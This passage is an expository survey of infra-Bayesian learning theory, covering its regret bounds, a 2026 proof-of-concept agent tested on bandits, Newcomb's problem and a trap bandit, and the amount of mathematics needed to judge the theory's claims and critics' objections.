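How fast the coefficient shrinks with ε determines how fast regret grows with T. Leaving out logarithms and the cost of estimation, Appel and Kosoy give these cases:

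| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret grows at most like | Regret grows at least like |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | (their lower bound does not apply) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds do not match, but given a good enough estimator, they are close enough to determine which classes are learnable in the 2025 sense. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and not learnable if it shrinks more slowly than every positive power.

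### Learning to protect tigers

One application is to problems with finitely many states and actions in which a credal set governs each transition. The tiger conservation problem is an example, with two states, two actions and three years per episode. In the learning version, the group does not know the ranges of extinction probabilities and has to learn them from many separate populations, looking after each for three years. We rescale the rewards so that each episode's total is at most 1.

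With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy's bound grows as √(H²S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. For the tigers, this is √(9 · 8 · 2 · T) = 12√T. Because of the omitted factors, only the growth rate is meaningful. With a hundred times as many populations, the average regret per population falls about tenfold. Under the best earlier bound, which grows as T^(2/3), it would fall less than fivefold.

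The class of all such hypotheses is too large for the estimator, so Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a vaguer one that is true whenever the original is. The vaguer hypothesis recommends one action for each state and year. It predicts only that, for this action, the expected reward plus the value of the next state is at least some number, and it makes no predictions about the other actions. In the tiger example before rescaling, such a hypothesis could recommend managing the population in the first year and predict a total of at least 2.63 over the three years. Low regret under the vaguer hypotheses implies low regret under the originals. A Bayesian could not simplify this way, because a Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to the outcomes of every action.

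### Which assumptions affect the rate

The 2025 paper writes minima and maxima throughout, and compactness is the usual way to ensure they exist, but near-optimal choices are enough, as in Proposition 12. If the algorithm's distribution over actions comes within 1/√T of the best one on each round, the bound increases by at most 2√T, which does not change a growth rate of √T or faster.

Compactness of the hypothesis class matters more in Appel and Kosoy's Proposition 1, which relates two versions of the coefficient. The proof uses Sion's minimax theorem, which requires compactness, to swap a minimum and a maximum. The proof of the main bound does not use this proposition.

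For infinite classes, the number of hypotheses needed to approximate the class matters more than whether the class is compact. When there are finitely many observations, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many hypotheses so that every member of the class is within a chosen distance of one of them. They then enlarge each of these to include everything within that distance, and run the estimator on the enlarged hypotheses. The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses chosen. If the class is compact in the distance they use, this number is finite for every chosen distance, but it can be arbitrarily large. For a class described by Z parameters, the logarithm grows only in proportion to Z ln T, which is why classes defined by linear constraints are learnable at a rate of about √T.

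The distance here is the Hellinger distance, which, like total variation, compares the probabilities of sharp events. Over infinite sequences, total variation puts coins with biases 0.5 and 0.501 at the maximum distance. That problem does not arise here because a hypothesis describes a single round, and the Hellinger distance between single flips of the two coins is about 0.0007.

Kosoy and Pathak proved the most recent result in this line, for bandits with linear reward whose arms are points in one ball and whose outcomes are points in another. Each hypothesis imposes linear constraints on the average outcome. Their learner has regret of about √T and runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem's description. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that lower bound was already known.

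The key assumption is transversality, which rules out constraints that only touch the edge of the outcome ball or come arbitrarily close to doing so. More exactly, there must be a single positive number S for the whole class such that, for any point outside the ball that satisfies the constraints, the distance to the ball is at least S times the distance to the allowed outcomes.

A disc of radius 1 shows why (the example is not from the paper). Suppose a hypothesis fixes the height of the average outcome at c, so the allowed averages form a horizontal chord, and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. An error of 0.015 in the height changes the worst reward by about 0.0001 near the middle of the disc (from c = 0 to c = 0.015), but by about 0.10 near the top (from c = 0.98 to c = 0.995). The largest S that works for a given height is √(1 − c²), which is about 0.1 at c = 0.995 and 0 at c =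 1. The hypotheses with c from 0 to 1 form a compact family, and the worst reward varies continuously with c, but no positive S works for all of them. Transversality is therefore a stronger requirement than compactness and continuity together, and the regret bound grows as S shrinks.

The learner does not have to identify the true hypothesis. If the adversary only ever uses part of the freedom that the constraints allow, the learner cannot infer the rest from the data and does not need to. A simpler version of the algorithm, with regret of about T^(2/3), illustrates this. It plays the same arm for a block of about T^(2/3) rounds, averages the outcomes, and enlarges its set of possible outcomes only if the average falls outside that set. A million rounds would be split into a hundred blocks of ten thousand rounds each.

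Kosoy and Pathak also require an efficient learner's regret to be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T raised to a fixed power less than 1. Requiring only that average regret vanish would be too weak, because a learner that needs exponential time could delay its hard computations until enough rounds had passed for its running time to count as polynomial. Several small generalisations of their setting are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have efficient learners. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for problems such as the tigers is not efficient, and they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of about √T on these problems.

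## A working agent with finitely many outcomes

The algorithms behind these regret bounds exist as proofs. In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues posted what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so the agent faces the same options in every round. Each belief is a finite list, and so is the set of policies. The program therefore tests how much an agent can do without using limits, closures or compact spaces.

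### How the program works

Only the minimal points of a belief affect lower expectations, and the program stores only the extreme ones, which are not mixtures of others. The belief in the running example is stored as two entries, p and q, each with b = 0.

Larger beliefs come from two operations. A Knightian mixture joins the components' lists of a-measures without weighting them. A classical mixture takes one a-measure from each component and averages them with prior weights, in every combination. Classically mixing ten beliefs with two a-measures each therefore gives a list of up to 2^10 = 1,024 a-measures. An agent could avoid this growth by keeping the ten beliefs separate, because the lower expectation of the mixture is the weighted sum of their lower expectations.

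After an observation, the program updates only the entries on the list. This is enough because the update is linear and creates no new extreme points. In the running example with y worth 0, the even mixture of p and q is (0.35, 0.25, 0.4). Learning that y did not happen reduces this mixture to (0.35, 0.25), which is still halfway between the updated p and q. Normalising also preserves mixtures, because it shifts and rescales every entry in the same way.

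The program also needs a short description of each history. For an arm whose reward is 1 or 0, it records only the number of pulls and the total reward, because the order of results does not matter when pulls are independent. For 100 pulls, this reduces 2^100 possible sequences of results to 101 possible totals.

The program's policies may be random, unlike those considered so far. The program computes the lower expectation of each policy on a finite grid of action probabilities and picks the policy for which it is highest. It then draws an action from that policy and passes both to the environment, which lets a simulated predictor respond to the policy itself.

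A grid always contains a best policy, but that policy may not be the best overall. In the earlier problem of a prize in one of two boxes, choosing the left box with probability x guarantees min(x, 1 − x). The optimum, x = 1/2, is on a grid with steps of 0.1 but not on one with steps of 0.2, where the best policies guarantee only 0.4.

To check the code, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure containing the same grid of hypotheses that an ordinary Bayesian agent used. The minimum over one a-measure is that a-measure's value, so the two agents should behave identically. On four two-armed bandits with matched random seeds, their regret curves were identical.

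### Two arms known only by their ranges

In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, by a mechanism unknown to the agent. Arm 1 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.3 and arm 2 guarantees at least 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2.

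Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain the true probabilities lie at one corner of the allowed range. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls arm 1. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the better arm in the actual environment, whereas regret in the learning theorems is relative to the best worst-case value. The table gives their version of regret per pull at the four corners. Its last column, which is not from their paper, is for an agent that pulls arm 1 with probability 3/8.

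| Probabilities for arms 1 and 2 | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 | Arm 1 with probability 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case regret is 0.3 per pull, against 0.5 for a Bayesian agent that settles on arm 1. But this is a weak comparison, because the Bayesian agent starts out certain of a single environment and no evidence can change its mind. A uniform prior over the allowed ranges gives the arms average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, so a Bayesian agent with that prior would also pull arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the ranges alone do not determine a prior, so a Bayesian agent's behaviour depends on an extra assumption.

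The randomising agent has a lower worst-case regret than either, about 0.19, provided that whatever sets the probabilities cannot foresee its random choices. But it guarantees a reward of only 0.3625 per pull. The infra-Bayesian rule maximises guaranteed reward, which does not necessarily minimise this kind of regret.

An agent that always pulls arm 2 never benefits if arm 1 is better. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But over a long run, an agent can learn from arm 1 and still keep the guarantee, as in any infra-bandit. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms the problem reduces to an ordinary adversarial bandit. Exp3, a standard algorithm for such bandits, then has regret of about √T against the worst-case value and runs in polynomial time. It also does nearly as well as the best single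 arm in hindsight, so if the probabilities stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, its average reward would approach 0.7, while the infra-Bayesian agent's would stay at 0.4.

### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

In the program's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

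(2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is 1/2 whatever the agent does. The expected reward is $10 times this probability, plus $1 times the probability of two-boxing:

10[(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

The reward rises with p if 20α > 11, or α > 0.55. The agent should always one-box above this threshold, earning 10α dollars on average, and always two-box below it, earning 11 − 10α dollars on average. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy throughout. Because the reward is linear in p, an optimum always lies at p = 0 or p = 1, so even a coarse grid search finds it.

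The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. It one-boxes because its model gives outcomes for whole policies, and an agent maximising ordinary expected reward with the same model would too. The setup needs no Nirvana. The experiment shows an advantage over causal decision theory, which two-boxes, but not over evidential decision theory, which, according to Aryal and colleagues, also one-boxes. They argue that evidential decision theory reaches the right answer for the wrong reason and can fail in similar problems, but the experiment does not test one.

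They report optimal behaviour in two other kinds of problem, including Death in Damascus. In that problem, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where it expects the agent to go. Some of these problems require a randomised policy, so the spacing of the grid can matter for them.

### The trap bandit

In the remaining experiment, the agent has something to learn. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives 1 more often is a trap that occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

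The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives a reward more often, and has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the risky world. The greedy Bayesian agents always take the action with the highest expected reward. The others use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Regret is the expected reward lost over the whole run compared with a policy that knows the true world.

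| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 4.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 38.4 | 8.0% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 624.0 | 64.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 580.8 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
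| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. In a risky world, the trap arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trap adds 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret amounts to one pull of the trap. The greedy agent with the wrong prior typically pulls it 65 times, because it continues until the first catastrophe proves that the world is risky. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls of the trap is 63 per cent, close to the rate in the table.

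A calculation that is not in the paper suggests why the infra-Bayesian agent is careful. Suppose an arm has probability r of being the one that pays more often. One pull is worth 0.3 + 0.4r if the world is safe and 0.3 − 9.6r if it is risky. The risky value is always lower, so the agent behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that the world is risky. It looks for the arm that pays less often and stays with it.

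In a safe world this leads to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose that arm 99 times out of 100. Choosing at random would have given a regret of about 20. Median regret does not reflect rare disasters, but including them does not reverse the comparison. When 1 per cent of worlds are risky, a Bayesian agent that treats the world as safe loses roughly 600 in each risky world, which adds only about 6 to its average regret.

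The badly performing Bayesian agents also have an unusually inaccurate prior, giving the risky world a probability of 1 per cent when the true figure is 99. By the same arithmetic, if an agent gives the risky world probability s, the arm that gives a reward more often has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10s, and the other arm has 0.3. A greedy agent therefore avoids the trap whenever s is above 0.04. A prior of 10 per cent would still be far from the truth, but the agent would avoid the trap.

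### How far the title's claim holds

The paper's title states that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical ones in worst-case robustness. The experiments support this for the classical agents that Aryal and colleagues chose, which can do very badly if their priors are wrong. But the experiments do not show an advantage over a Bayesian agent with a reasonable prior, which would pull the same arm in the interval experiment and does equally well in the risky trap worlds.

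An infra-Bayesian agent also depends on the belief its designer gives it. If the belief in the trap problem had covered only safe worlds, the agent would have pulled the trap, and the first catastrophe would have had probability 0 in every world it considered possible. Giving a range for a quantity is often easier than giving a prior, but the range can still be wrong.

The experiments also do not separate infra-Bayesianism from other worst-case methods. Robust reinforcement learning methods, which Aryal and colleagues describe as closely related, have planned against the least favourable model in a set since at least 2005. They would choose arm 2 in the interval experiment for the same reason. The update rule distinguishes Aryal and colleagues' agent from these methods, but no experiment compares this rule with conditioning each distribution separately.

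Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear. If the interval probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 on every pull. Its regret would be 0 if measured against the best worst-case value, as in the learning theorems, because no policy guarantees more than 0.4. The linear growth reflects the hypothesis's weak guarantee, so a longer run would not reduce it.

### What the program replaces and what it leaves untested

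For these problems, ordinary finite operations do the work of several topological results:

| In the general theory | In the program |
|---|---|
| An infinite canonical set of a-measures | A list of its extreme minimal points |
| Compactness, so that a worst case exists | The smallest number in a list |
| Compactness and semicontinuity, so that a best policy exists | The largest value on a grid of policies |
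| Distributions over infinite destinies | Counts of pulls and rewards |
| Closure after an update | Updating each entry in the list |

The program's largest omission is multi-step decisions. Its grid covers a single choice, but an agent that plans ahead needs a policy that gives an action for every history, and there are soon too many policies to list. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the backward method from the tiger example, which avoids listing every policy in suitable problems. Aryal and colleagues report that work on multi-step problems is under way, but no later implementation seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

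The experiments also don't cover the setting of the learning theorems, where an agent weighs several hypotheses that each contain Knightian uncertainty. In the trap bandit, safe and risky worlds belong to one hypothesis, so the agent has no prior probabilities over them and can't learn that the world is probably safe. Runs of about 100 pulls are too short to test learning in the limit. The experiments also leave open continuous states, large hypothesis classes, and function approximation, which replaces exact tables with a fitted model such as a neural network.

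Larger problems would be hard for the program to solve even without continuous states. A grid in steps of 0.01 has 101 policies for two actions but about 4 trillion for ten. A better search method cannot always avoid this difficulty. In the bandits of Kosoy and Pathak, the closest later work, finding the best arm becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite set) instead of a ball, even when the learner already knows the true hypothesis. Having finitely many outcomes therefore does not by itself make the worst-case rule easy to compute.

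## How much mathematics a reader needs to judge the case

Judging whether infra-Bayesianism makes sense usually requires getting through a lot of topology and measure theory first. One reader, who had given up on both the original posts and a simplified version, asked online whether the heavy mathematics was necessary. The reader guessed that an agent keeps a convex set of distributions, discards those its observations rule out, and judges each action by its lowest expected value among the rest. The reader suspected that this was wrong but did not know why. The error is in how the agent updates, and an example with a single coin flip is enough to show it.

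### Six claims and four levels

The conceptual case consists of six claims. The mathematics behind the theory comes in four levels: finite sums and minima; limits and compactness for sequences; weak convergence and functional analysis; and the strict topology and domain theory. The table gives the lowest level a reader needs to check each claim, assuming finite alphabets and bounded rewards.

| Claim | Lowest level | What there is to check |
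|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents lack a general guarantee when the truth is outside their hypotheses | Finite sums | A counterexample |
| A partial hypothesis can restore a guarantee | Finite sums and minima | One inequality |
| Worst-case choice is the right rule | No level settles it | Whether the rule suits the decision |
| Updating can agree with earlier plans | Finite sums and minima | The rearrangement of a sum |
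| The theory handles predictors | Finite sums for one round, limits for endless play | A payoff table, then continuity in the policy |
| Agents can learn such hypotheses | Limits | An argument about averages |

### What finite sums can settle

The first claim needs only a counterexample. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a 2022 post by Thomas Larsen, describes a world made of two bits. A Bayesian agent gives positive probability to 00, 01 and 10, but none to 11. If the world is 11 and the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0 and will bet on that at any odds.

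Whether real agents are in this position is a separate question. Larsen argues that an agent cannot fit a model of the whole world in its head, because the world contains the agent. A commenter replied that this is not true in general, because a program can contain a compressed description of itself. Counting shows that most worlds, but not all, are too complex for a given agent to model. An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, so it cannot have a different state for each of the 1,048,576 worlds that 20 bits can describe. But it can describe some of those worlds exactly, such as the one in which every bit is 0. Deciding whether our own world is too complex for an agent takes a further judgement.

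A Bayesian can still succeed in some such cases without a general guarantee. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity. If every even bit of a sequence is 0 and the odd bits follow no computable rule, the sequence as a whole is outside the method's hypotheses. Even so, the normalised version of the method assigns 0 a probability that tends to 1 on the even bits. This is essentially the pattern that Kosoy and Appel use to motivate partial hypotheses. Whether a corresponding result holds when the even bits are 0 only with some fixed probability was still an open question in 2023.

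The second claim takes one line to verify. If the true distribution is in the agent's set, the expected reward under it cannot be lower than the minimum expected reward over the set. The hard part is finding a set that contains the true distribution and still has a useful minimum.

For the fourth claim, Kosoy and Appel give an example that also works as a test question for this level. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

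- In Copy, it gets 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

The agent will say "tails" if it sees tails. What should it plan to say if it sees heads, and should it change that plan when the coin shows heads?

| Answer to heads | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
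|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". Seeing heads rules out neither environment, since both gave it probability 1/2. From then on, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that only discards impossible distributions sees a tie. Kosoy and Appel's rule also keeps the 0.5 and 0.25 that the agent would have earned if the coin had shown tails, which the reader's guess left out. These are the second terms in the sums above, and with them "tails" is still better.

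Finite sums are also enough for single-round prediction problems. Larsen works through Newcomb's problem and its transparent version with payoff tables, including the case where the worst-case rule goes wrong.

### Where limits come in

Learnability describes what happens as discounting vanishes, so a reader needs to understand limits to follow the sixth claim. Beyond that, the proof that an optimal agent learns a learnable class takes little more than averaging. Endless games with predictors also require limits, because the question is whether a very late change of policy can affect the present.

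A test question for this level, not taken from a published source, is whether "every other bit is 0" and "a red light comes on at some time" are equally good hypotheses. They are not, because a finite history can refute only the first. If the light has not come on yet, it may still come on later. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are closed sets, and closing the second one adds every other distribution over destinies, so it becomes the same as knowing nothing. This is reasonable for a discounting agent, because very late events hardly affect its utility.

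A reader needs more probability theory to follow the explicit regret bounds, but not much more topology. *New Paper*, Kosoy's 2025 announcement of the bounds with Appel, says that readers who aren't interested in the examples can stop at page 11.

### The two upper levels

A reader needs to understand weak convergence to follow the general proofs, such as Gelb's proof in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* that an optimal policy exists.

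Anyone ready for such proofs should be able to answer this question. Let distribution k spread its probability evenly over the dial readings 1/k, 2/k, and so on up to 1. What do these distributions converge to, and what happens to the probability of a rational reading? They converge weakly to the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The average reading, (1 + 1/k)/2, converges to 1/2, as weak convergence requires. But the probability of a rational reading is 1 for every k and 0 under the uniform distribution. Weak convergence allows this because the indicator of the rational numbers is not continuous. The duality theorem for infinitely many outcomes also requires this level of mathematics.

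The fourth level concerns spaces that are not compact, such as a counter that can show any whole number. A test question is why the strict topology excludes complete ignorance about such a counter. The reason is that a bet paying 1 if the number is at most n is worth 0 to an ignorant agent, however large n is, but the limit of these bets as n grows is a certain payment of 1, which is worth 1.

Domain theory also belongs at this level. Computer scientists use it to describe infinite objects through finite approximations. Kosoy and Appel's introduction links to a March 2021 post that applies it to inframeasures, but none of the six claims depends on domain theory.

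### What the expositions leave out

In the 2020 posts, Kosoy and Appel described the proofs behind their decision theory as quite difficult and inessential to read, and they expected the formalism to become more elegant. Appel later commented under the introduction that many of the results could now be explained better from scratch, and that the Nirvana trick, once a hack, now followed from the mathematics. Appel was planning a continually updated textbook and a set of exercises, believing that people learn more by proving results themselves than by slogging through the old posts.

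Larsen observed that most people who try the original sequence seem to "bounce off" it. Several writers have written shorter accounts, each covering a different part of the case.

Updating gets the least attention. In a January 2021 account, Adam Shimi explains why an agent must track both the relative weight of each distribution and the reward from branches it did not reach. Shimi reports switching between twenty Wikipedia pages to follow the original, and simplifies it by assuming finitely many outcomes. An a-measure is then a point in ordinary space, with one coordinate for each outcome and one for the constant. The distribution p of the running example becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), and computing the value of a payoff takes four multiplications and a sum. Shimi leaves out the harder half of the duality proof and the theory of learning.

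Larsen leaves out a-measures and updating, and calls any convex set of distributions an infradistribution. Some of the questions under the post can't be answered with this simplified version. One reader asked where the set of environments comes from, whether it contains everything consistent with the observations, and whether distributions that fit the data better should count for more. Larsen had to introduce a-measures and prior weights to answer.

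David Matolcsi wrote *Performance guarantees*, which is about learning, in February 2023 after studying the theory for three months as part of a fellowship. The post uses limits and credal sets but no a-measures or predictors. His *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, from April of that year, explains in words that the aim is for a fairly narrow class of hypotheses to be enough to guarantee that an agent does nothing very stupid in any environment. It refers readers to the longer post for exact definitions.

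Gelb's 2025 sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, comes closest to covering everything. It mostly uses credal sets, "for mathematical simplicity". Its outline includes learning, planning and predictors, but not the duality theorem or the update rule.

The missing update rule might not matter much to Kosoy. In an online discussion of why the theory generalises sets of probabilities, Kosoy doubted that the guarantees need a good update rule and said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. Kosoy also said it was unclear how general the hypotheses need to be. The early work on learning suggested sets defined by linear constraints, which are a special case of credal sets. A reader who stops at credal sets may therefore see most of what the learning results use, but will miss the answer to the coin problem.

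### Objections that no topology would answer

The third claim, that worst-case choice is the right rule, is not mathematical. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, but a reader still has to decide whether to accept those axioms.

A commenter on Kosoy and Appel's introduction worried that an agent playing a bandit game would have to consider a meteor that might come through the ceiling. Appel replied that this depends on how the agent represents the meteor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better arm guarantees 0.6 if there is no meteor, that any arm is worth 0 if there is one, and that saying goodbye to one's family is worth 0.05 either way. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, playing is worth 0 in the worst case, so it says goodbye. If it gives probability 0.95 to the ordinary game and 0.05 to a hypothesis under which anything may happen, playing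 is worth 0.57, so it plays. The arithmetic is simple, but the theory does not determine which of the two beliefs the agent should have.

Matolcsi objected that low regret allows an agent to act wastefully when it has unexpected good luck. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and otherwise expects the worst. If the rain then stops and it finds a coin, which together are worth more than an unburned hand, the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore to learn, and that the first chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove, and that the weather should not affect whether it touches the stove. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior never finishes exploring, because touching the stove might always have some undiscovered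 benefit.

Other objections concern the choice of hypotheses and prior. In another of Matolcsi's examples, one action lowers the agent's reward at each step it is taken and has no other effect. The agent's observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long reward if it keeps taking this action until a certain step. No reward comes, and the promise is repeated with a later date. If the prior gives such promises a fairly high probability of being true, and every other hypothesis makes the messages very unlikely, an optimal Bayesian agent keeps complying. It stops only when the date is so distant that discounting makes the promised reward too small to justify the action, and by then it has wasted a substantial part of its effective lifetime. The class of hypotheses is learnable, since none of them involves permanent harm, but it does not contain the true environment. An infra-Bayesian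 agent with a similar prior can make the same mistake. Matolcsi suspects that a prior based on simplicity might protect both kinds of agent.

Kosoy considers it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and tractable. One reason is that deep learning is a simple method that works across many fields, which suggests that a mathematical explanation exists. This is reason to hope that such a prior exists, but it does not identify one.

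Matolcsi's broader review of the theory was mostly critical, mainly of its usefulness. Matolcsi doubted that the first AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous would be close to any ideal agent, and asked whether a better understanding of the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian optimisers would have helped British generals to predict Napoleon. Matolcsi also found few external results, meaning ones that someone outside the theory would have asked for (Newcomb's problem was the main exception), and advised new researchers to attempt the underlying problems themselves before studying the formalism. Kosoy answered that the line between internal and external results is blurred, because bounds for simple bandits may be necessary steps towards stronger ones, and a strong enough regret bound would be evidence that an algorithm is close to general intelligence.

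The review predates the regret bounds of 2025 and 2026 and the program of Aryal and colleagues, so its complaint about the number of results is partly out of date. The bound for problems like tiger conservation seems external even by Matolcsi's standard, since it improves on an earlier bound for the same kind of problem. The newer work doesn't address the Napoleon objection, because that objection concerns how far real systems are from the ideal.

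### Objections that turn on the mathematics

One proposed solution to the stove problem is to add hypotheses that limit bad luck, such as "the stove always burns, and everything else loses the agent at most c per step on average". It is hard to choose the period for this average, and Matolcsi considers two options. If the period is a fixed window, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the hypothesis, whatever the window. If the period is the agent's whole discounted lifetime, the hypothesis has to depend on γ, and the class may stop being learnable. For example, the stove might turn things to gold after burning the agent for half its lifetime. With γ = 0.99, that is about 50 burns, and the number grows as the agent becomes more patient, so greater patience doesn't make the hypothesis easier to test.

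A third option would be to use the long-run average, but after topological closure the hypothesis would place no constraint on luck. Any finite run of bad luck is compatible with a low long-run average, since good luck may follow, so closing the set adds every distribution, as with the red light. (Matolcsi does not make this argument, though he saw no third way to define the average.) A reader who knows only the finite examples would have no reason to suspect that such a natural hypothesis rules nothing out.

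Another critic called the Nirvana trick a shell game, because it gives certain cases infinite value only so that the agent will ignore them, when one could cross them out instead. That seems right for a single round with a known predictor. A commenter under Larsen's post similarly asked why not just combine Bayesianism with updateless decision theory. Kosoy replied to the shell-game criticism that newer versions of the theory do without Nirvana, and that the comparison should be between agents that have to learn what game they are in. A classical reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in some repeated games with predictors, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal. Kosoy conceded that blind trial and error over whole policies would also work, but wants algorithms that exploit regularities in the world. This part of the dispute is about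 a limit, so a reader needs the second level of mathematics to check it.

The same exchange includes a reason for excluding transparent boxes with a perfect predictor. To succeed there, an agent must follow its plan even after it sees something to which its hypothesis assigned probability 0. But a learner that sees such a thing should discard the hypothesis and rely on others. Kosoy suspects that an impossibility theorem underlies this conflict, while the critic expects learning agents to resolve it. Nobody offered a proof.

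Matolcsi's most serious objection is to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which an agent values the computations that the universe runs. Its utility functions cannot give any computation a value below zero. An agent would therefore create a hell in return for an ice cream, because the suffering would count for nothing. Kosoy accepts that this is a serious problem. One partial answer is that in a finite universe, a hell takes up room that the agent could have used for something good. Matolcsi later argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same restriction if one adds a fairly natural assumption. Moving to a finite setting would not remove the restriction, because it concerns the sign of the utilities rather than their behaviour in a limit.

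### Who needs the rest

People who want to extend the theory need more than finite sums. Physicalism uses probability distributions over convex sets of distributions over sets of sets of computations, and Matolcsi struggled to calculate even the simplest toy example. People working with continuous observations need to know which events have continuous indicators and which limits exist, while checking the general proofs requires knowing which topology each step uses.

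An outsider who skips this mathematics has to take several results on trust, including duality for infinitely many outcomes, the translation of acausal hypotheses into environments with infinitesimal probabilities, and Kosoy's theorem that communicating hypotheses with finitely many states are learnable. Few people can vouch for them. In 2023 Matolcsi reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the original sequence. With so few readers, errors can last, as the flawed duality proof for non-compact spaces did for more than a year.

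Skipping the proofs is safer than skipping the definitions. A reader can accept the duality theorem on trust and still judge every claim in the table. But a reader who doesn't know that hypotheses are closed sets, or that they must vary continuously with the policy, may wrongly take a finite example as typical. For example, if a predictor requires a single round of one-boxing, the agent has an optimal plan when the game is finite but not when it is endless.
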